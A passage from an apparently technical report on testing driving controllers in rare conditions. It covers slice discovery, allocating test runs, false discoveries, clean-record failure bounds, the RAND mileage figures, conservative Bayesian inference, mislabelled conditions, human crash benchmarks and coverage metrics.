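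A minimum slice size can also exclude rare conditions. By default, SliceLine ignores any slice with fewer than 32 cases or less than 1% of the data, so it would drop the ten rare runs of a random test before scoring them. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a slice search for large datasets, also sets a minimum size. When a feature has too many values, SliceFinder groups the uncommon ones together as "other values". These choices suit a developer who wants to raise average accuracy, but a tester looking for rare weaknesses should sample the rare conditions more heavily before the search starts.

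### Clusters and hidden subgroups

Both programs need a table of conditions, which camera images and traffic recordings don't come with. An *embedding* method uses a neural network to turn each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases end up close together. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use a network trained on inputs paired with text, which places images and phrases in the same space. Their method has three steps:

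1. Embed all the test cases.
2. Fit a statistical model that groups cases if they lie close together and also share the same true label and the same prediction. For example, a classifier that associates birds with skies may report birds in empty skies, and those images would form a group.
3. Average the embeddings in each group, subtract the average of the group's most common class, and look for the phrase that best matches what remains.

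Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The rare slices in these tests made up 1% to 10% of their class, which would be common for a driving condition.

When Eyuboglu and colleagues used the trained photo classifier's internal activations as the embedding, precision dropped by nearly 15 percentage points. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to a likely reason: training teaches deep networks to disregard variation that doesn't matter for their task. A controller that never learned to distinguish wet roads from dry ones may embed them in the same place, so the embedding should come from a different network.

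*Exploring Semantic Clustering and Similarity Search for Heterogeneous Traffic Scenario Graph* (2025) learns embeddings of whole traffic scenarios, while *Dynasto* describes each failure by the relative positions and speeds of the two vehicles in the last steps before the collision. Clusters made only of failures can show how a controller fails but not how often. To calculate a slice's failure rate, the tester also has to count the successful runs in the same cluster.

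Discovery methods matter because even a sensible slice can hide a much worse one, as with the car that handles shallow water but always fails in deep water. Medical researchers call this *hidden stratification*. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. In a well-known case recounted by Eyuboglu and colleagues, classifiers for collapsed lungs had learned to detect the chest drains used to treat the condition. They often made errors on patients without a drain, who were still waiting for treatment.

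More metadata helps only if it is relevant to the failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the metadata developers have. The 2019 study addressed this by completing the set of labels, auditing errors for patterns, and clustering. Checking a suspected pattern has become easier. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), Yang, Hong and colleagues have a language model go through a dataset and pick out the cases that meet a criterion the user states in words.

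### How many runs each slice should get

Once the slices are fixed, the tester has to divide the runs among them. If slice k gets n_k runs and x_k of them fail, its estimated failure rate is f̂_k = x_k / n_k. The *stratified estimate* of the overall failure rate weights these by exposure:

F̂ = p₁f̂₁ + p₂f̂₂ + … + p_K f̂_K

If the runs are independent and the exposures are known, its variance is

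Var(F̂) = p₁²f₁(1 − f₁)/n₁ + … + p_K²f_K(1 − f_K)/n_K

The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, which measures how far the estimate typically lies from the true value. When the tester estimates average return instead of the failure rate, the variance of the return within each slice replaces f(1 − f). The weights correct for the sampling, so the tester can choose any nonzero number of runs for each slice.

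Here are three ways to spend 1,000 runs in the 99%/1% example:

| Allocation | Ordinary runs | Rare runs | Standard error, overall | Standard error, rare slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 990 | about 10 | 0.0014 | 0.095 |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 0.0014 | 0.013 |
| Neyman allocation | 912 | 88 | 0.0011 | 0.032 |

With random sampling, the estimate for the rare slice is nearly useless because its standard error is almost as large as the failure rate of 0.1. Splitting the runs equally between the slices makes that standard error seven times smaller and hardly changes the variance of the overall estimate. Under random sampling, each slice contributes about half of that variance. The equal split halves the ordinary slice's runs, which roughly doubles its contribution, but almost eliminates the rare slice's contribution.

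*Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the overall standard error for a given number of runs. It makes n_k proportional to

p_k × √(f_k(1 − f_k))

so a slice gets more runs if it is common or if its outcomes vary a lot. In the example, the ordinary slice comes to 0.0313 and the rare one to 0.0030, which gives the rare slice 8.7% of the runs. That is about nine times its exposure but far less than an equal split would give it. An equal split, or something close to it, is better for a tester who mainly wants to know how the controller does in the rare condition.

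The formula depends on the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, so testers usually estimate them first with a small pilot. A bad guess has little effect on the precision of the overall estimate. If the tester expects a 1% failure rate in the rare slice when the true rate is 10%, that slice gets 31 runs and the overall standard error is still only 0.0011. However, the rare slice's own standard error rises from 0.032 to 0.054. A pilot with no failures in a slice is more dangerous, because the formula then gives that slice no runs. Setting a minimum number of runs for every slice prevents this.

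### Slices that look bad by chance

Finer slices expose more hidden subgroups, but each slice contains fewer runs. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports a 50-point increase in one planner's failure rate on a slice of four turning scenarios, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 100 points, so the true increase could be almost any size.

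When there are many small slices, some will look bad by chance. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 slices 50 times, and the controller's true failure rate is 2% in every slice. Each slice has a 1.8% chance of showing four or more failures, an observed rate of at least 8%. On average, about two of the 100 slices will therefore seem at least four times as bad as they are. The chance of at least one such slice is 83%.

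Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely in SliceLine because it usually requires large slices and people inspect the short list it returns. In this example, the minimum slice size of 1% of the data is 50 runs, so all 100 slices would qualify. The size penalty would keep slices whose failure rates are high only by chance off the list, but even at α = 0.95 it would also exclude a slice with a real failure rate of 10%.

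The oldest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% risk over 100 slices, each slice is tested at the 0.05% level, so it is flagged only if it fails at least six of 50 runs. This makes false alarms rare, but a slice with a true failure rate of 10% would be flagged only 38% of the time. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, which is closer to what a tester reviewing those slices wants to know.

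Chung and colleagues point out that such procedures either require the number of tests in advance or become too strict as it grows, which doesn't suit a search that may stop at any time. SliceFinder instead uses *α-investing*, in which the search starts with a budget of false-alarm risk, uses some of it on each test, and regains some whenever a test finds a significant slice. This limits the expected number of false discoveries relative to the expected number of all discoveries. SliceFinder puts its whole budget into each test because it assumes that the first slices it tests are the most likely to be real. Since it tests large slices before small ones, the budget may run out before it reaches a rare condition.

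If the tester can do new runs, confirming the suspicious slices is better than applying any correction. The tester writes down the definitions of those slices, draws fresh cases from each, and ignores the old results. Rerunning the old cases isn't enough, because a slice may have looked bad only because of which cases the first test happened to include. Suppose the tester does 200 new runs for each suspicious slice and keeps the slice if at least ten fail. This would keep fewer than 1% of slices with a true failure rate of 2%, and more than 99% of slices with a true failure rate of 10%. The tester should report the new failure rate, because the old one is too high on average when slices are picked for looking bad.

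*Partial pooling* helps when new runs are too expensive. It moves each slice's estimate towards the average of all slices, and moves it further if the slice has few runs. A common version is

estimate = (x + s × m) / (n + s)

where x is the number of failures in n runs, m is the average failure rate and s sets the strength of the pooling. With m = 2% and s = 100, a slice with 4 failures in 50 runs goes from 8% to 4%. A slice with 40 failures in 500 runs has the same observed rate but only goes down to 7%.

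The value of s should come from the data. In the example with 100 equal slices, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the observed spread is no larger than that, the data give no sign that the slices differ, and s should be very large. If the spread is much larger, s should be small.

Pooling assumes that, before the test, the tester has no reason to expect one slice to be worse than another. This is a poor assumption for a condition that training almost never included. If a flooded-road slice has a true failure rate of 10% and the controller fails 5 of 50 runs, pooling would estimate the rate at 4.7%, mostly because the controller drives well on dry roads. It is safer to pool floods with other kinds of deep water, or at least to report the unpooled estimate next to the pooled one.

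### Is it neglect or difficulty?

A condition with a confirmed failure rate of 10% may be hard rather than neglected in training. To tell which, the tester needs to know how well another controller can do in the same slice.

The easiest comparison is between the controller and an existing *baseline*, such as a rule-based planner or an older version of the controller. The difference between their scores in one slice is the *baseline gap*. In the work-zone test by Ghosh and colleagues, the rule-based planner scored about 20 points higher than the best learned planner. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* tested two learned planners on the same 64 scenarios in which the vehicle ahead brakes. Flow Planner failed in 42% of them and Diffusion Planner in 11%, so most of Flow Planner's failures were avoidable in principle.

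Both controllers should run on the same cases, because pairing removes much of the noise that comes from some cases being harder than others. Suppose the tested controller fails in 10% of 500 rare cases and the baseline fails in 4%, and the tested controller fails every case the baseline fails. The standard error of the gap in failure rates is then 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.6 if each controller ran on a separate set of 500 cases. Chung and colleagues suggest using the difference in loss between two models as the loss in a slice search. SliceFinder would then look for slices where a new controller is worse than the old one.

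A large gap proves that better performance is possible, at least with the information the baseline receives, but it doesn't prove that training neglected the condition. The baseline may have better sensors, or it may be so cautious everywhere that it would be useless in ordinary traffic. In the earlier fast-action example, a controller that always acts slowly beats one that always acts fast by 100 points in the rare condition. Yet when the loss is 100 and the controller can't observe the condition, always acting fast is the best policy, so training has neglected nothing. The gap in ordinary slices is also worth checking, because a controller that trails by as much everywhere is just weak. If there is no gap, the condition may be hard, or both controllers may have neglected it.

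Training a *specialist* removes some of these doubts. A specialist has the same network design and observations as the tested controller but trains only on the slice being examined. If it does much better on cases held back from its training, neither the design nor the sensors can explain the failures. The comparison favors the specialist, though, because it never has to work out whether the rare condition holds. In the fast-action example, a specialist trained on the rare condition would learn to act slowly and never fail, but no controller that has to handle both conditions could do the same without losing the gains from acting fast. If the specialist does no better, that is only weak evidence that the slice is hard, because it may have had too few rare cases to learn from.

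The most direct test of neglect is to retrain the controller with the condition appearing more often and everything else unchanged, including the number of training episodes, the reward and the algorithm. The tester should train several copies of each version with different random seeds, since copies trained in the same way can differ. If the slice failure rate falls and the other slices don't get worse, the original training had given the condition too little weight or too few samples. If it falls but other slices get worse, there is a trade-off, and whether the original balance was wrong depends on the exposures and on how serious each kind of failure is. If nothing improves, the condition might be hard, the network might be too small, or the reward might penalise the failure too lightly.

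The ADV-0 experiments come fairly close to this test. They compare controllers trained on recorded traffic with controllers trained against an adversary, a program that steers another vehicle and learns to make the controller do badly. In scenes with a critical time to collision, and with other vehicles reacting to the car, the share of runs with a near miss fell from 94% to 65%. In scenes with hard dynamics it fell from 85% to 55%. Near misses exclude collisions, so a controller could improve its score by crashing. But averaged over the four slices, the share of time in which only very hard braking could have prevented a collision also fell, from 70% to 34%, which suggests the improvement is real.

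Many of the original controllers' dangerous moments were therefore avoidable, but it is less clear that rarity caused them. The adversary targets whatever the controller is currently bad at, so it changes more than the frequency of one condition. The retrained controllers also crashed less in ordinary recorded traffic, in 16% of runs instead of 21%, so some of the gain in the rare slices probably comes from better driving in general. Measuring the rest would require raising the share of a single condition in steps and checking whether its failure rate falls faster than the others.

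## How many tests does a rare failure need?

A few dozen runs are usually enough to see a failure in a controller that fails in 10% of the runs in a slice. If a controller fails only once in a million runs, most tests will find no failures, and the tester then has to decide how much that result proves.

### The bound after a clean record

Suppose that the runs are independent and that each fails with probability f. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which shrinks as f grows. The tester looks for the value of f at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

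(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 1,000 failure-free runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%, meaning that a controller with a higher failure rate would pass all 1,000 runs less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so it need not be 95%.

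When estimating the failure rate in a rare condition, only runs in that condition count towards n. If the condition has 1% exposure, 1,000 random runs include about ten from it, and ten successes give an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. The overall bound of 0.3% doesn't rule out frequent failures in the rare condition, because a controller that failed in 30% of those runs would fail in only 0.3% of all runs. To bring the bound for the rare condition down to 1%, the tester needs about 300 runs in it without a failure.

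The bound rises to 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. A team that requires zero failures will also reject many good controllers. In a test just long enough to prove a given bound, a controller whose true failure rate is half the bound has only a 22% chance of passing. If its true rate is a tenth of the bound, the chance is 74%.

### Three questions about road deaths

The best-known use of this arithmetic is a 2016 study from the RAND Corporation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, treat each mile as a run and take their benchmark from American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They ask three questions, and the answers (all at 95% confidence) are far apart:

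| Miles needed to show that the car's rate is | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| below the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the clean-record bound, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any Kalra and Paddock knew of, would need 12.5 years to drive that far at 25 miles an hour, day and night.

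The second question is about precision, which depends on how many failures the tester observes. To estimate a low rate to within a fraction δ, the tester needs (1.96/δ)² failures, or 96 for a precision of 20%. At the human death rate, observing 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. The tester needs the same number of failures for any subset of conditions. If a controller fails in 10% of rare runs, fewer than 1,000 rare runs are enough, but if rare conditions make up 1% of runs, a random test would need nearly 100,000 runs to include that many rare ones.

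The third question is how many miles it takes to show that the car beats the benchmark, and the answer depends on how much better the car really is. For a car with 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 5 billion miles. But that test has a power of only 50%, so half the fleets that really are 20% safer would fail it. At 80% power, the test takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car is only 5% safer.

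Their formula relies on a normal approximation, which they consider suitable for more than about 30 failures, so it shouldn't be used for much safer cars. For a car with 90% fewer deaths, it gives about 70 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation shows that 435 million miles with at most one death would be enough, and such a car would pass that test 92% of the time. The billions of miles are needed to prove a small improvement.

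Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot show a vehicle is safe before release through test driving alone and should add other methods, such as accelerated testing and simulation.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if the road test were the only evidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that the calculation should also count what developers knew before the test. That knowledge may come from simulation, experience with similar systems, or checks on a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without using machine learning.

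Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete *prior*, a probability for every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one. When a test has no failures, the answer also depends heavily on the prior's arbitrary details. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less:

- a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε
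- a floor that the failure rate certainly can't go below, because a tyre can burst on any car

Many priors fit these two statements. The method picks the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. For the claim that the rate is no higher than p, after n failure-free miles, the worst prior allows only two possibilities. With probability θ the car just meets its goal, and otherwise its rate is just above p. The remaining confidence is

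c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

In their main example, Zhao and colleagues set the goal at a hundredth of the human death rate and assume 90% prior confidence that the car meets it. The test only has to support the weaker claim that the car is as safe as a human driver. The odds of that claim start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so the test has to raise them by a factor of 2.1. This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. The two methods require about the same mileage when the prior confidence is close to 50%.

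The saving therefore comes from being 90% sure, before any road test, that the car is a hundred times safer than people. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, say that supporting prior beliefs strong enough for the levels of safety now wanted is an unsolved problem. Such beliefs are probably hardest to support for rare conditions, since simulations and checks before the road test mainly cover conditions that someone thought of. The method also never supports a claim stricter than ε, however long the car drives.

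A single death changes the picture completely. For the claim that the car is as safe as a human driver, with the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles as in their examples, the formulas give:

| Method | Miles with no deaths | Miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 95% bound | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

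A company that had driven 69 million clean miles and then had one death would need almost 1.5 billion more miles without another. After a death, the worst prior is one that puts the good car at the floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts as overwhelming evidence that the car is bad. The floor made no difference while the record was clean, but now raising it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁴ would reduce the requirement by 211 million miles. It is hard to see how anybody could tell those two values apart.

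The type of failure can matter too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by stepping in needlessly or by missing a danger. If the monitor has no recorded failures, it makes no difference whether the log separates the two types. After one failure, an assessor who doesn't know its type can regain 95% confidence with enough further successes. An assessor who knows the type, but has set a floor only for the two types together, can never regain it, because under the worst prior a good monitor never makes that kind of mistake.

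If the assessor sets a floor for each type, recovery becomes possible, but it can take about a thousand times as many successes as when the type is unknown. A less detailed log can therefore lead to a more optimistic conclusion, even with a method designed to be cautious. The case with no recovery reflects the weak prior more than the monitor. An assessor who believes that both kinds of mistake are possible should say so before the test.

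### Errors in exposure

A tester who has measured the slice failure rates still needs exposures to calculate the overall rate. If the assumed exposure of a rare slice is too high by Δ, and that of ordinary operation too low by the same amount, the overall estimate is too high by

Δ × (f_rare − f_ordinary)

The running example has failure rates of 10% and 0.1%. Assuming an exposure of 2% instead of 1% raises the estimated overall failure rate by half, from 0.199% to 0.298%, and assuming 0.5% lowers it by a quarter. More test runs won't correct either mistake.

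Exposure also determines how many runs a slice needs. Suppose a team wants floods to add no more than B to the overall failure rate. If floods have exposure p, the slice failure rate must stay below B/p, which takes about 3p/B failure-free runs. For B = 1 in 100,000, that is 300 flood runs at an exposure of 0.1%, or 3,000 at 1%. An exposure that is too low by a factor of ten therefore makes the test ten times too short. (As with the Bonferroni correction, a team with many slices needs a stricter bound for each.)

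Estimating exposure from driving logs requires the same calculation as estimating a failure rate. To estimate an exposure of 0.1% to within 20%, the tester needs 96 independent occurrences, or about 96,000 logged trips. But flooded trips cluster in storms, and if two storms produced all 96, the log contains closer to two independent observations than to 96.

Exposure also changes when the service moves to a new area. If a fleet that has never driven in snow expands to a city where snow covers the roads on 2% of trips, its clean record elsewhere can't alone rule out a failure on every one of those trips. Summer tests likewise can't show how often the fleet will fail in winter conditions they didn't include.

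Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a second city needs if the assessor has some confidence that it is no more dangerous than the first. They start with 69 million miles without a death in the first city, enough to claim human-level safety there. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no testing. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million.

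The last figure is odd, since the first city needed only 69 million miles from scratch. Zhao and colleagues explain that the first city started with 90% prior confidence in the engineering goal, while the second has only the weaker premise that it is probably no worse than the first. A very long clean record in the first city can even increase the mileage required in the second, because the most pessimistic explanation for the record is eventually that the first city was unusually safe. A breakdown by slice seems more useful than one overall confidence, because it shows which conditions differ and therefore need the new miles.

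### Runs that are not independent

The bound of 3/n holds only if the runs are independent. Suppose a tester does 1,000 flood runs, 20 on each of 50 streets, and none fails. If the runs are independent, the bound is 0.3%. If the controller always does the same thing on a given street, the test has only 50 independent results and the bound rises to about 6%. Outcomes on the same street are likely to be correlated when failures are concentrated in particular conditions. If that correlation is 0.5, a standard correction divides the 1,000 runs by 1 + 19 × 0.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 95 independent runs and a bound of roughly 3%.

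*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who suspect that failures cluster. The model's two unknowns are the failure rate and the probability that a failure follows another failure. In one example, the assessor starts with 75% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. As failure-free runs accumulate, confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound rises at first but eventually falls, even if the assessor gives clustering only a small prior probability.

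The worst prior includes a controller whose runs either all fail or all succeed. If such a controller has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it has a 9,999 in 10,000 chance of never failing. A controller that meets the goal but has independent failures would eventually fail, so a very long record without failures favours the first kind. A single failure among successes rules out the first kind, so confidence that the controller meets the goal can eventually rise higher with a few failures than with none.

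No real car behaves like that, but a test that never reaches the conditions where a car fails would give the same results. Salako and Zhao mention unrepresentatively easy test cases and undetected failures as possible reasons for a suspiciously clean record. The practical answer is to vary the streets, storms and traffic, because another thousand runs on the same 50 streets would add little.

Some systems, such as the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, are simple enough to contain no faults. For these, confidence can stop rising as failure-free tests accumulate, but it doesn't fall. If the assessor is 70% confident that there are no faults and gives clustering a probability of 10%, Salako and Zhao's formula limits confidence to 87.5%, so no amount of failure-free testing would bring it to 95%. Salako and Zhao don't expect driving software to be free of faults, so the fall in confidence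 is the relevant result for cars.

### Mislabelled conditions

So far the tester has known which runs belong to the slice. With millions of logged runs, a program usually has to find them. Suppose that flooded roads make up 0.1% of operation and that a classifier searches the log for them. It recognises 95% of the flooded runs (its *recall*) and wrongly labels 1% of the others as flooded (its *false-positive rate*). The controller fails in 20% of flooded runs and 0.1% of the rest. In a million runs, this gives:

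| True condition | Runs | Labelled as flooded | Failures among those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded | 1,000 | 950 | 190 |
| Not flooded | 999,000 | 9,990 | 10 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,940 | 200 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 labelled runs, or 8.7%, are genuine. The slice therefore appears to have a failure rate of 200/10,940, or 1.8%, when the true rate is 20%. Although the classifier sounds excellent, using its labels lowers the measured failure rate by more than nine tenths.

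The overall failure rate is correct if the tester uses the same labels to measure both exposure and failure rates, because each mislabelled run is counted once, whichever slice it is in. The overall rate is wrong if the exposure comes from another source. For example, weather records may give the correct exposure to floods, 0.1%. Multiplying that by the flood slice's failure rate of 1.8% makes the contribution of floods 11 times too small.

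The share of labelled runs that are genuine depends mainly on the false-positive rate. For half of them to be genuine, that rate would have to be about 0.1%, roughly equal to the exposure. A stricter threshold can achieve this, but the classifier will then miss more floods. It may well miss the strangest ones, where the controller could do worst.

If the tester knows the genuine share π, the true rate follows from the apparent one:

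true rate = [apparent rate − (1 − π) × rate elsewhere] / π

To estimate π, people have to check a random sample of the labelled runs by hand. In a sample of 200, about 17 will be genuine floods, so the estimate of π has a standard error of about 23% of its value. Checking all 200 failures is also useful, because 190 of them are genuine and show what goes wrong. The formula assumes that mislabelled runs fail as rarely as other dry runs, which is doubtful if the classifier confuses floods with heavy rain, since heavy rain may itself cause failures.

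Mislabelling does much less harm when most labels are accurate. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for documented pregnancies and found 5,333 confirmed crashes. Adjusting for misclassification raised the estimate to 5,467, an increase of only 2.5%.

### False alarms about failures

The same arithmetic applies to an alarm that detects failures. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 runs fails, and that the alarm catches 99% of failures but also goes off in 1% of the other runs. In a million runs, 100 fail. The alarm goes off for 99 of those and for 9,999 runs that did not fail, so about 1% of alarms are real. Counting alarms as failures would make the controller's failure rate look about a hundred times higher than it is, whereas the error in the flood classifier example made performance look better.

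Subtracting the expected false alarms hardly helps. If the tester assumes a false-positive rate of 1% but the true rate is 0.98%, the corrected number of failures is negative. Someone has to review about 100 alarms for each real failure.

*Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses failure prediction when harmless moments outnumber critical ones by more than 10,000 to 1. The first model in its method discards clearly harmless moments, with a threshold low enough to keep most of the critical ones. A more complex model then sorts the rest, and a last stage refines the predicted probabilities using only episodes that end in a critical event.

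Filtering in stages might help. If two filters each keep 99% of failures and let through 1% of harmless runs, and their mistakes are unrelated, about half of the final alarms are real. In practice, the harmless runs that the first filter lets through are likely to be difficult for the second as well. Bai and colleagues report that their method beats the usual ones on a simulated moon lander and a simulated two-legged walker. These results are encouraging, but both tasks are very different from driving in traffic.

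### Benchmarks from human drivers

Comparing a car with human drivers requires a human failure rate. The RAND calculations treat this rate as known exactly, but Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the death rate for any single year is only an estimate and that it changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has been around 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, without improving. A higher human death rate lowers the number of failure-free miles required, so these values reduce the 275 million miles to between 214 million and 272 million.

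Injuries and minor crashes raise a bigger problem, because many are never reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock estimate 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported cases are included, compared with 77 and 190 reported. *Counting the Uncounted* cites studies that found large gaps in other countries too. About two-thirds of road injuries in Queensland had no matching police record, and French police recorded only 37.7% of casualties. In New Zealand, police recorded fewer than two-thirds of vehicle occupants who went to hospital. The share varied with age and injury severity, so a single correction factor for all crashes is too crude.

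*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that operators of automated cars in the United States have to report crashes far too minor to require a police report, so comparing their crash rates directly with recorded human rates is unfair to the automated cars. Suppose a fleet reports every crash and has 300 per 100 million miles. Its rate is 58% higher than the recorded human rate but 21% lower than the corrected one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* therefore compares only crashes serious enough for a police report, using two definitions of "serious enough" to bracket the uncertainty.

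The human rate should also come from similar driving. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) warns that national rates are often not comparable because the driving environment, the age of the vehicles and the definitions of severity differ. The usual remedy is to weight human rates by how much the automated fleet drives in each set of conditions. Suppose that people have 300 crashes per 100 million miles on city streets and 100 on motorways, and drive 30% of their miles in cities. Their overall rate is 160, but the right benchmark for a fleet that drives only in cities is 300.

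*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes two ways researchers have built such benchmarks for robotaxis. One starts from police reports and corrects for vehicle type, road type and under-reporting. The other uses insurance claims and matches the human rate to the zip codes where the cars drive. Claims avoid the gaps in police records, but they presumably miss some minor damage that drivers settle without an insurer.

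All of these rates require mileage as well as crash counts, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that only a few operators' mileage is available in practice. The paper instead compares the kinds of crash each group has, which doesn't require mileage, so it can include every operator that files reports. But this comparison can't show which group crashes more often.

A human benchmark for a rare slice is harder still. The tester would need to know how many crashes people have on flooded roads and how many miles they drive on them, and the mileage is much harder to find. The benchmark would also rest on few crashes. If the automated fleet and the human drivers each have 96 crashes, each rate is known to within about 20%, but the ratio between them only to within about 28%. Some people also turn back when they see deep water, so those who drive on may be unusually confident or have unusually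 tall cars.

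## How can one tell which conditions have not been tested?

A test record with no failures is evidence only about the conditions that occurred in it, so a tester also needs to know which conditions were missing. *Coverage* is the share of a defined set of conditions, or of their combinations, that the tests included. Coverage depends as much on how the tester defines the set as on the tests.

### Four measures of coverage

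Suppose a tester describes every run by ten yes/no factors, such as rain, darkness and roadworks. There are at least four things to count:

- *Single conditions*: ten factors have 20 values ("rain", "no rain" and so on), and a value counts as covered once any test includes it.
- *Combinations*: the factors form 45 pairs with four settings each, which makes 180 pairs of values. There are also 960 triples and 1,024 complete combinations.
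- *Visited states*: these are the situations that the car gets into during a run. The tester might divide speed into six bands and the distance to the vehicle ahead into ten, and count how many of the 60 cells the car enters.
- *Exposure*: this is the share of real operation that falls in the complete combinations that the tests include.

The table below compares two test sets. The pairwise set has six tests, chosen by a method explained in the next part. The one-at-a-time set has eleven: one with every factor at "no" and ten that each switch a single factor to "yes". For exposure, we assume that each factor holds in 5% of operation, independently of the others. For visited states, we assume that the car enters 27 cells in the pairwise tests and 24 in the one-at-a-time tests.

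| Coverage of | Pairwise set (6 tests) | One-at-a-time set (11 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 100% | 75% |
| Triples of values | 69% | 50% |
| Complete combinations | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Visited states | 45% | 40% |
| Exposure | 60% | 91% |

The one-at-a-time tests cover 91% of exposure because most runs have at most one unusual condition. But they never combine two, so a controller that fails only when it is both dark and wet would pass them all. The pairwise tests include that combination, but nearly all of their exposure coverage comes from the one test with every factor at "no". Each of the other five tests sets six rare factors to "yes", a combination that would occur in about one of every 80 million runs.

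State coverage also depends on the controller. One that never gets within 30 metres of the vehicle ahead can enter at most 42 of the 60 cells, no matter how many tests the tester runs. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes *situation coverage*, which records the situations the tests have produced and how often each occurred. An empty cell may mean that the controller is careful or that the tests were too easy. The tester can find out by starting some runs inside the empty cells.

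*WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging simulated driving tests, combines single-condition and pairwise coverage into one score by taking a weighted average, because driving failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour. With equal weights, the pairwise set would score 100% and the one-at-a-time set 87.5%, but neither score would measure how much of real operation the tests cover.

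A covered condition isn't necessarily a well-tested one, since a single success only rules out failure rates above 95% (at 95% confidence). De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, therefore let the tester require n examples. They sort recorded driving into categories, such as another car cutting in, and attach tags, such as "truck". If N is the number of scenarios in a category that carry a given tag, then

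coverage = sum of min(n, N) over all tags and categories / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

De Gelder and colleagues measured coverage in drone recordings of over 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, using ten categories of driving situation and 18 tags. Every tag occurred at least ten times in every category, so tag coverage was 100% for a required minimum of ten occurrences (n = 10). However, only about 75% of the moments in the recordings belonged to any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two categories as broad as "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road" would also cover 100% of moments. None of the 18 tags concerned the weather, so the 100% tag coverage doesn't show whether the recordings included driving in rain.

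### Pairs and larger combinations

A *covering array* is a set of tests that contains every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more if the tester wants. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls it the most commonly used kind of test set in its field and lists several tools that generate one, including ACTS and PICT. For ten yes/no factors, these six tests are enough to cover every pair:

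| Test | Factors set to "yes" |
|---|---|
| A | none |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| D | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| E | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
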